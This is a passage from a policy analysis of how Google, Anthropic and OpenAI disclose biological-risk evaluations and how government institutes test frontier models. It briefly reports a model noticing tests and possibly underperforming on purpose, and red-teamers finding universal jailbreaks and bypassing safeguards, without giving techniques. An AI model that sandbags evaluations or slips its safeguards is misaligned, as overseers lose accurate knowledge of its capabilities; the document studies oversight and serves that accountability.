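In the report's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it "cannot rule out" that Argon without safeguards is approaching CBRN uplift 1 for biological information. Google has added safeguards in response. The word "approaching" is odd because the rule Google described in 2025 was to apply safeguards if it couldn't rule out that a model had reached the level. In practice, the result is much like OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.5 as High.

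Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks take up about twelve pages of the Argon report, compared with about three in the report on Gemini 3 Pro. The report has separate sections on whether Google's safeguards catch chemical and biological requests and how well they resist jailbreaks. It also has a section on whether the model recognised these tests and deliberately underperformed, a useful addition because a low score would then understate what the model can do. According to Mowshowitz, Argon is much more likely than earlier models to notice that it is being tested, and the evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed.

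Mowshowitz approved of the report's greater length but couldn't interpret many of its scores. He also complained that Google switched between two older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. These criticisms apply to the report as a whole, and his clearest example of a selective comparison concerns flattery, not biology.

### How Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses several kinds of biology evidence to conclude that the model had not reached CBRN uplift 1. Google found the model's information accurate and "occasionally actionable", but generally not novel, complete or detailed enough to help attackers significantly.

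Google reports scores only for the multiple-choice tests. It shuffled the answer options and asked each question several times to reduce the effects of chance. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, with a notable gain in planning DNA cloning. Its score on SecureBio's virology test showed no statistically significant change.

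Google's chart compares Gemini models only with each other, so "no change" could mean that the model still scored below human experts or that it had already passed them. SecureBio later provided part of the missing comparison. In a report on one of OpenAI's models, it noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, was the first model it had evaluated to outscore every expert who took the virology test.

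Google describes the other results in words. For its red-teaming, experts designed attack scenarios and divided them into stages. Each stage had a short summary of what someone could find on the internet, and the experts tried to get more than that from the model. They found minimal uplift, mostly time saved in compiling public information.

Google doesn't say how much time an attacker could save. Saving an afternoon is very different from saving six months. Google could have given a rough figure, along with the number of experts and scenarios, without describing the scenarios.

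The laboratory evidence doesn't cover Gemini 3 Pro. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted physical laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and some with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google calls the preliminary results a "useful signal" and counts them among the evidence that didn't show dangerous uplift, but it gives no figures. To apply the results to Gemini 3 Pro, a reader has to assume that the newer model wouldn't have helped the novices much more. The gains on LAB-Bench are a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

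### The biology alert that went away

A model is supposed to trigger an alert threshold, an early warning, before it reaches a critical capability level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, triggered the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1. Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical capability level itself, but decided after further analysis that it hadn't.

Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro didn't trigger the alert, even though it beat Deep Think on LAB-Bench. Google had revised its framework in the meantime. It says the new version focuses on how much harm a model would add in the real world, while the old one looked mainly at the model's abilities in isolation.

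That is a reasonable thing to measure, and Google kept its biology safeguards in place as a precaution. But readers can't tell whether the alert went away because of the model or the new method. Google could have cleared this up by stating whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered the old alert. Anthropic's new definition of CB-2 creates the same problem, and both companies changed their definitions while their models were improving.

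Google revised the framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on the blog frontierrisk, calls the new version an improvement overall but its governance section thin. The post says the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

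*Open Letter Background Information*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline of what followed the release. Google's first safety report came out almost a month later and didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't identify them. The further technical reports it published by June didn't name them either. When the biology results appeared, they scored poorly on the STREAM checklist.

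Some of the delay was company policy. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (9 May 2025), Google says that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family and that the next would follow the general release of the 2.5 series. Waiting makes sense for many subjects, since a preview can still change, but it makes less sense for misuse, because attackers can use a public preview too.

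On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI's page for the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. According to TIME, they wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent".

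PauseAI's background paper makes two accusations against Google, based on commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. It says that Google violated the spirit of one commitment by publishing late and leaving out external testing, and explicitly violated another by not disclosing whether governments had taken part in the tests, even when reporters asked.

Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release, so the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to release it. This answer to the question about government involvement came about five months late. It doesn't rule out testing by other outsiders before the release, or show whether UK AISI examined biology.

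None of the disputed information was hazardous. Kidron argued that people should "know the identity of those who have tested it". A list of testers or a date seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### Unnamed testers

By Gemini 3 Pro, Google disclosed more about outside testing, but it still didn't name the testers who examined chemical and biological risks. It refers to them as "the third party evaluator(s)", so even their number is unclear. Google says it chose outside groups for their expertise and that they used their own methods.

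The testers worked with an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar to the final one. Google's account of their work leaves out how much time they had and whether the model could still refuse their requests. The second omission matters a lot, because refusals can hide a model's knowledge.

Google summarises what the testers found but doesn't publish their results. In a red-teaming exercise, the testers judged that the model might save time for people with technical training, but that it was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. Google gives no rating of the potential for misuse in biology, though it reports that the testers for radiological and nuclear risks rated it "moderate" in those areas, the second-lowest of four levels.

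Google says the outside findings were consistent with its own. That claim would be stronger evidence if the testers could confirm it. Mowshowitz made this point about Gemini 3 Pro, arguing that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer. He hoped the government institutes were among the testers but saw nothing to verify it.

Some testers may prefer to stay anonymous for security or commercial reasons, but not all do, since OpenAI names SecureBio and CAISI in its cards and Google itself names Panoplia Laboratories.

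### Google's agreements with the government institutes

UK AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. According to The Indian Express, these agreements give the institute access to models before deployment so that it can assess their capabilities and risks. In October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the institute's tests of Gemini 4 Argon. The tests were meant to identify risks and test safeguards before Google released the model more widely, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. At the time, Argon was available mainly to vetted cybersecurity specialists, so the institute was involved at an earlier stage than it had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

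When Google launched Argon, it said it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access" (quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*). This does not establish that the government tested the model's knowledge of biology. The process created by the June executive order selects models for their cyber abilities, and Google cited those abilities as its reason for restricting access to Argon.

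All of these statements concern access to models. Neither Google's statement nor Narayan's mentions a fuller biology report, but the agreements could still provide for one, since a launch announcement and a ministerial speech are unlikely to list documents.

Google's own policy is a weak guarantee that governments will receive one. The 2025 framework provided for informing authorities about "unmitigated" risks. If Google still uses that wording, Argon might not qualify, because Google has added safeguards. Officials would then rely on Google's judgement that the safeguards work, which is one of the things they would most want to check.

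The table compares Google's practice with that of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the accounts discussed so far, none of the three companies mentions giving government testers a fuller biology report.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Card almost a month late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; for Argon, the card's latest listed date is 13 days after the announcement | System card with each new model, and a risk report every three to six months | System card with each major release, but no periodic risk report |
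| Biology detail | For Gemini 3 Pro, scores for multiple-choice tests and descriptions of everything else | Scores and some thresholds; marked redactions in the February 2026 risk report | Scores for all seven GPT-5.5 tests, but no overall judgement |
| Named outside testers | Panoplia Laboratories for the laboratory trial; other biology testers unnamed | CAISI and UK AISI, mainly for safeguards | SecureBio and CAISI for GPT-5.5; UK AISI for safeguards in 2025 |
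| Stated private sharing | An earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro for outside testers; Argon through the US pre-release process | Models with different levels of protection, safeguard documents and live classifier scores | Less restricted models, unreleased safeguards, misuse guidance and the monitors' written reasoning |

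## Which disclosures to governments are required, and which are voluntary?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described giving governments access to models, but they have not described giving them a fuller biology report. Neither US federal law nor California's law requires them to give governments such a report when they release a model. The European Union comes closest to requiring one.

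### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024. In the seventh commitment, the companies promise to explain publicly how they assess and manage severe risks, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agree to give "more detailed information which cannot be shared publicly" to trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

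The clause leaves a company a lot of room because it doesn't name any document, set a deadline or define a trusted actor, and the company decides what is appropriate. A company that showed an unredacted report to METR and nothing to any government could argue that it had complied.

A "home government" is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. For all three companies that is the United States, since Google made the commitment rather than its London-based AI division. UK AISI can still count as a trusted actor, but the clause gives it no special rights.

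The eighth commitment is to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in risk assessments, "if at all". PauseAI's complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro was partly about this commitment. Google faced an open letter and some bad press, but the commitments are voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking them.

### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI's first agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They didn't provide for publishing anything about the tests. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities.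 It counts these five companies as all the major American developers, which leaves out Meta.

Under the agreements, a developer supplies a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can test it in a classified setting and bring in evaluators from other agencies, who also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI's announcement mentions "information-sharing" but no document that a developer must provide.

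If a company declines, CAISI can't compel it. The centre could still test the released product as an ordinary customer, but only with the safeguards on.

A company might have other reasons to cooperate. TechTarget questions whether the separate early-access scheme that President Trump ordered in June will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. The administration can also hurt a developer in other ways. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its rules on autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Neither dispute was about refusing a biology test, but a company with federal customers would probably hesitate to refuse one.

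UK AISI's agreements are voluntary too, and Britain has less leverage over American companies. The US government might also pressure a willing developer not to cooperate, as the reported White House request to delay British testing suggests.

### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which includes the risk of large-scale harm from models that help people develop biological weapons. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission expects the chapter to be relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other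 means that it does.

A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the EU market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks. The AI Office is supposed to receive it without redactions, except those that national security law requires. This exception could matter for biology, because an American developer might be unable to send the office a result that the US government has classified.

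The Code also calls for some raw data: at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to measure how often a model succeeds, but they can reveal something odd about a test. For instance, five of GPT-5.5's answers to the protein-binding task might be enough to show why it scored 0.4%.

The rule on public summaries is weaker: a signatory must publish a summary of its model report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms, and the company can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore satisfy the Code with a public document much vaguer than the cards that Reed and colleagues criticised, as long as the AI Office had the full report.

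The AI Office is a regulator, and biology is a small part of its work. But the Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts, so it could find people able to judge a virology result. The Commission must keep what it learns confidential, which protects hazardous details but means the public may never hear whether it agreed with the developer.

### California's SB 53

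California's frontier AI law, SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so biology results belong in the summary. But the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. For example, it doesn't require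 margins of error or human baselines.

Large developers also send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries cover only the risks from a company's internal use of its models, such as a model evading its developer's controls. They mostly don't cover the main biology worry, which is that a customer will get help with a weapon.

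The law allows a developer to redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must keep the unredacted information for five years but doesn't have to give it to the state.

Suppose a developer writes a 60-page internal report on a model's biology tests, turns it into a 12-page section of a system card and redacts two paragraphs before publication. SB 53 requires the developer to explain the redaction and keep the two paragraphs for five years. This retention rule doesn't cover the other 48 pages, because they were never part of the published document. The Office of Emergency Services receives nothing beyond the public card. If the developer also released the model in Europe and had signed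 the Code, the AI Office would be entitled to a full account of the risk assessment.

SB 53 still gives developers a reason to write honest summaries. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who report problems, and an investigator could compare a suspicious summary with the retained text. BillTrack50 puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

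The confidential summaries of internal risk are exempt from public-records requests, and only officials who need them may see them. The state may pass reports from employees and reports of serious incidents to the federal government. That provision doesn't include the summaries, so CAISI wouldn't necessarily learn of a biology concern in one of them. A worrying test result wouldn't normally count as a serious incident, because for biological weapons the definition requires actual harm.

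### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act would have required large developers to make their unredacted safety and security protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). These requirements wouldn't have guaranteed the state access to biology results, because a protocol describes how a company manages risk, not how a particular model performed.

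Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

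Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas the original version would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted protocol (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The department has broad power to make rules under the act, so it might eventually ask for more detail than California does. But it usually regulates banks and insurers, and would need outside help to interpret an uplift trial.

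An Illinois bill, SB 315, also addresses audits. How much an audit reveals about biology risk depends on its scope. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could approve a badly designed test if the company ran it on schedule.

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives more than the public | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
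| What the recipient gets | Model report on risks, test results and safeguards | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Reports modelled on California's |
| Grounds for cutting the public version | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Closely follows California |
| Protection from disclosure | The Act's confidentiality rules | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Confidential channel modelled on California's |
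| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech |
| Start | Enforceable from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

None of the three recipients is CAISI or UK AISI, the two bodies with a record of testing these companies' models for biological risk.

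### The voluntary steps of 2026

The White House order of June 2026 created a separate route for developers to offer the federal government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It provides for confidentiality, protection against insiders who might leak, and limits on how officials use a company's intellectual property. Those terms would also be useful for biology material, but the order covers access to models and doesn't mention developers' reports. The Congressional Research Service thinks participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results, so some non-public material could reach the government that way.

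Outsiders can't check the arrangement's terms. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess models independently while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

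Two other promises followed in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could compare a draft system card with the internal report behind it, which is impossible by testing the model alone. The benefit to government testers depends on whether the evaluator can tell them about any differences.

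At the end of the month, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. It promises "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. President Trump called it "morally binding". The measures CBS describes would give information to auditors and directors, but they don't include sending a fuller biology report to the government.

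### Bills in Congress at the start of December

By the start of December, Congress had not passed a law to replace these arrangements or override the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed that stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

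Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of the reported additions is specifically about biology. The American AI Security Act is more relevant because it would give the NSA access to models for reviews that include biological weapons, but it too covers access to models rather than to reports.

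Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Should developers have to submit the fuller version?

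The best argument for a legal duty to disclose is that voluntary sharing is least reliable when a government most needs it. A company with an awkward result can offer officials the model but withhold the report. It can also stop cooperating altogether, and the Congressional Research Service lists refusals by major developers as a possible gap in the federal scheme. A duty should add only a modest burden, because companies already write detailed internal assessments before major releases.

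Opponents have a fair concern about leaks. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. For biology, a stolen file might contain a detailed threat scenario, and sending copies to several states would create more chances to steal it. Officials could instead read the most hazardous pages at the company or in a secure government room, without taking a copy. They would find it harder to rerun the developer's analysis, but could still check whether the public summary was fair.

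Duplication is a weaker objection, at least for now. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, argued that differing state rules complicate business for nationwide companies and are especially costly for small ones. But small companies mostly fall outside the duties discussed here, and New York has copied much of California's law. Both states also accept approved federal rules in place of their own incident reporting, and they could treat a federal biology report the same way. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who defended state regulation on the same panel, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

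The lack of expertise is the most serious problem. If California simply extended SB 53 to cover full biology reports, the reports would go to an emergency-management agency that might not notice a missing baseline or a badly chosen threshold. A company could then truthfully say that the state had received everything, and the public might mistake receipt for approval.

CAISI has the relevant experience, but it has little money and no permanent director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported that some critics fear the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Supporters of the closer relationship think it could bring the centre more influence and funding.

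A narrow duty to disclose seems better than either the present arrangements or a requirement to send everything to several agencies. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, one expert testing body should be able to read the full biology assessment, even if the company has concluded that the model is below its capability threshold. That body should also be free to say publicly whether the company's summary is accurate. In the United States, CAISI is the obvious candidate, but Congress would first have to give it a secure legal basis, more money and protection from political editing.

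## What have the government testers done with their access?

The clearest result of the institutes' access is a series of repairs to biological safeguards in 2025. No comparable public evidence shows that either institute changed a company's view of how dangerous a model was. Most of what the public knows about the institutes' biology work comes from the companies whose models they tested.

### The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

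The joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 is an exception, because the institutes wrote the account themselves. US AISI and UK AISI, as they were then called, explain in their technical report that each ran its own tests during a limited period before the release. Staff tried the tests on practice tasks, fixed problems that might have held the model back, and then ran the full set. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

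The American institute tested Claude on biology using part of LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude trailed human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The institute published its methods and scores, including results with and without the tools.

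UK AISI said only that it was not publishing its own biology findings "at this time", and gave no reason. It may have used more hazardous questions than the Americans, whose questions and human scores were already public. It treated biology differently from cybersecurity, software development and safeguards, publishing its findings on all three in the same report. Biology takes up about six pages of the report and cybersecurity about fourteen.

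The institutes warned against treating any of the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so Claude might have done better with a bigger budget. Anthropic had the findings early enough to act on them, but the report has no section on what Anthropic did in response.

### Repairs to the safeguards in 2025

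The 2025 accounts mostly describe tests of filters, not of biological knowledge. In its September post, Anthropic reports that both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses directly. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. This is better evidence of the testers' influence than a patch, because a company would be unlikely to do that much work over a trivial finding. The testers produced another jailbreak with an automated system, and Anthropic was still using it to improve its defences when it published the post.

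Anthropic never mentions biology in this post, but the connection is a fairly safe inference because the stronger filters it introduced with Opus 4 were aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes them that way in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. But readers can't tell how much better the filters became at blocking biology requests.

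OpenAI says UK AISI's biology work between May and August 2025 led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes, others to changes in policy enforcement or more classifier training. OpenAI also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they exposed configuration faults that let malicious material through without triggering moderation.

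OpenAI also reports the institute's overall opinion that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Near the end of the work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably flag a malicious user who tried this and that a ban would eventually follow.

That conclusion is plausible, but it's a prediction. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute, so the testers could see the warnings without losing their accounts. OpenAI could also have published how long it took to find a universal jailbreak in May and in August. Readers would have learned more from those two numbers than from "substantially strengthened", and the numbers wouldn't have helped an attacker much.

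OpenAI's own red-teaming network also tested these safeguards. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers in the network, all with relevant PhDs, submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, and that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Some of the overall improvement therefore probably came from testers outside UK AISI, although OpenAI attributes particular fixes to UK AISI.

CAISI's best-documented finding from that summer was about security, not biology. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with another technique in an attack that could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI describes this in the same post as UK AISI's biology work, so readers could easily credit CAISI with a biology finding by mistake.

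The institutes have confirmed the outline of these stories, but not the details. NIST (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Both it and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refer readers to the companies' posts.

Both institutes endorsed the posts, which is somewhat reassuring because they would probably have objected to a serious misstatement. But the companies still chose which findings to describe.

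### Four sentences about GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card summarises CAISI's biology tests in four sentences, or about 90 words. The first three describe the set-up, and the last gives the only result, that CAISI's testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in the relevant abilities compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5.

OpenAI doesn't give a score or say how many scenarios or experts CAISI used. It also doesn't link to an account by CAISI, which had stopped publishing its research by November, according to the Associated Press.

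The result offers limited reassurance because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High in biology, so a model no better than GPT-5 could still be dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. The word "broad" also leaves room for a large improvement in a narrow area. OpenAI could have written the same sentence if CAISI had tested twenty skills and found a big jump in two.

Refusals could have affected the comparison too. OpenAI calls the GPT-5 version "helpful-only" but describes the GPT-5.5 version as having "reduced refusals". If GPT-5.5 still refused some requests, CAISI might have underestimated how much it improved on GPT-5, unless CAISI corrected for the refusals. SecureBio had a similar problem when GPT-5.5 refused too often on one of its tests.

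Other cards give readers even less. The chapter on chemical and biological risks in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains no results from either institute. Google may have used one of the institutes to test Gemini 3 Pro, but it didn't name its outside biology testers.

| Account | What it covers | Length | Figures | Written by | Institute's own version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
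| Joint report, 2024 | American biology tests | About six pages | Scores and margins of error | The institutes | The report itself |
| Joint report, 2024 | British biology tests | One sentence | None | The institutes | Withheld |
| Anthropic's post, 2025 | Both institutes' tests of its classifiers | Several paragraphs | None | Anthropic | Short notes that refer readers to the post |
| OpenAI's post, 2025 | UK AISI's tests of biology safeguards | Several paragraphs | "More than a dozen" vulnerability reports, but no success rates | OpenAI | A short note that refers readers to the post |
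| GPT-5.5 card, 2026 | CAISI's biology tests | Four sentences | None | OpenAI | None linked |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, 2026 | No institute results in the biology chapter | None | None | Anthropic | None linked |

### The contrast with cybersecurity

In the same card, OpenAI devotes sixteen sentences to UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. On the institute's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded within five attempts 90.5% of the time (±12.9 points), compared with 71.4% (±19.8 points) for GPT-5.4.

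The scores and margins are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 and GPT-5.4 would have solved 15. GPT-5.5 was probably better, but its lead would be only four tasks, and the two models' ranges overlap.

UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best result for any model was three in ten. OpenAI also reports the institute's caveats that the network had no active defenders, that GPT-5.5 failed a separate test involving an industrial control system, and that a larger computing budget would have improved its results.

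Some of this contrast comes from a difference between the two institutes, because OpenAI's five-sentence summary of CAISI's cyber tests has no scores either. OpenAI says only that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on two kinds of test and that experts saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex on other tasks. But the subject also seems to matter, because in 2024 UK AISI published its cyber results and withheld its biology results.

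There is good reason to keep biology scenarios secret, since a description of one could give an attacker ideas. Knowing that CAISI had tested twelve scenarios, or that the model had improved in three, seems much less useful to an attacker.

### A close decision about Mythos 5

An outside opinion could matter most when a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

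The strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might meet the threshold was a planning exercise about protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that plans like these would normally take an average of 72.5 working days, while the teams took 16 hours.

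Anthropic thinks access to Mythos 5 may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise was very small, though. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

Anthropic also reports no comparison group working without the model, so it's hard to know how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been.

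Expert testers found that Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas they considered new, had poor strategic judgement, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic says it couldn't check before the launch whether the model's biological designs would work.

Experts could reasonably disagree about this evidence, so the institutes' views would be useful. Anthropic names several outside contributors to its biology tests, including Deloitte, SecureBio and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. It also says that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions. CAISI or UK AISI may have contributed in this way, but a reader can't tell from the biology chapter whether either institute tested the model's biology capabilities or, if so, whether it agreed with Anthropic.

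### The June 2026 export order

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. The order's text was not public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't detail the security concern. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

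Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered this a minor problem because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes the problem sound much more serious, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

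Both accounts describe a cyber problem, as do the law firm Greenberg Traurig and *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). mattsbiodefense writes a biosecurity newsletter and would have had good reason to mention a biological problem if there had been one.

Fortune (2026) reported that the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but that Fable 5 was still restricted. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security risks. None of these accounts gives biology findings as a reason for the order.

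### Which effects are on record?

The institutes' work could lead a developer to fix a safeguard, change a decision about a threshold, delay a release or revise a public statement about risk. Of these, only safeguard fixes are documented for biology.

| Possible effect | Documented for biology? | Closest public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safeguard fixed | Yes at OpenAI, and very probably at Anthropic | Fixes in 2025 after the institutes reported weaknesses |
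| A threshold decision changed | No | CAISI found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's abilities, and OpenAI kept treating its models as High |
| A release delayed | No | UK AISI tested safeguards before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but OpenAI doesn't mention a delay |
| A public judgement revised | No | UK AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards had improved, but OpenAI doesn't report withdrawing an earlier claim |

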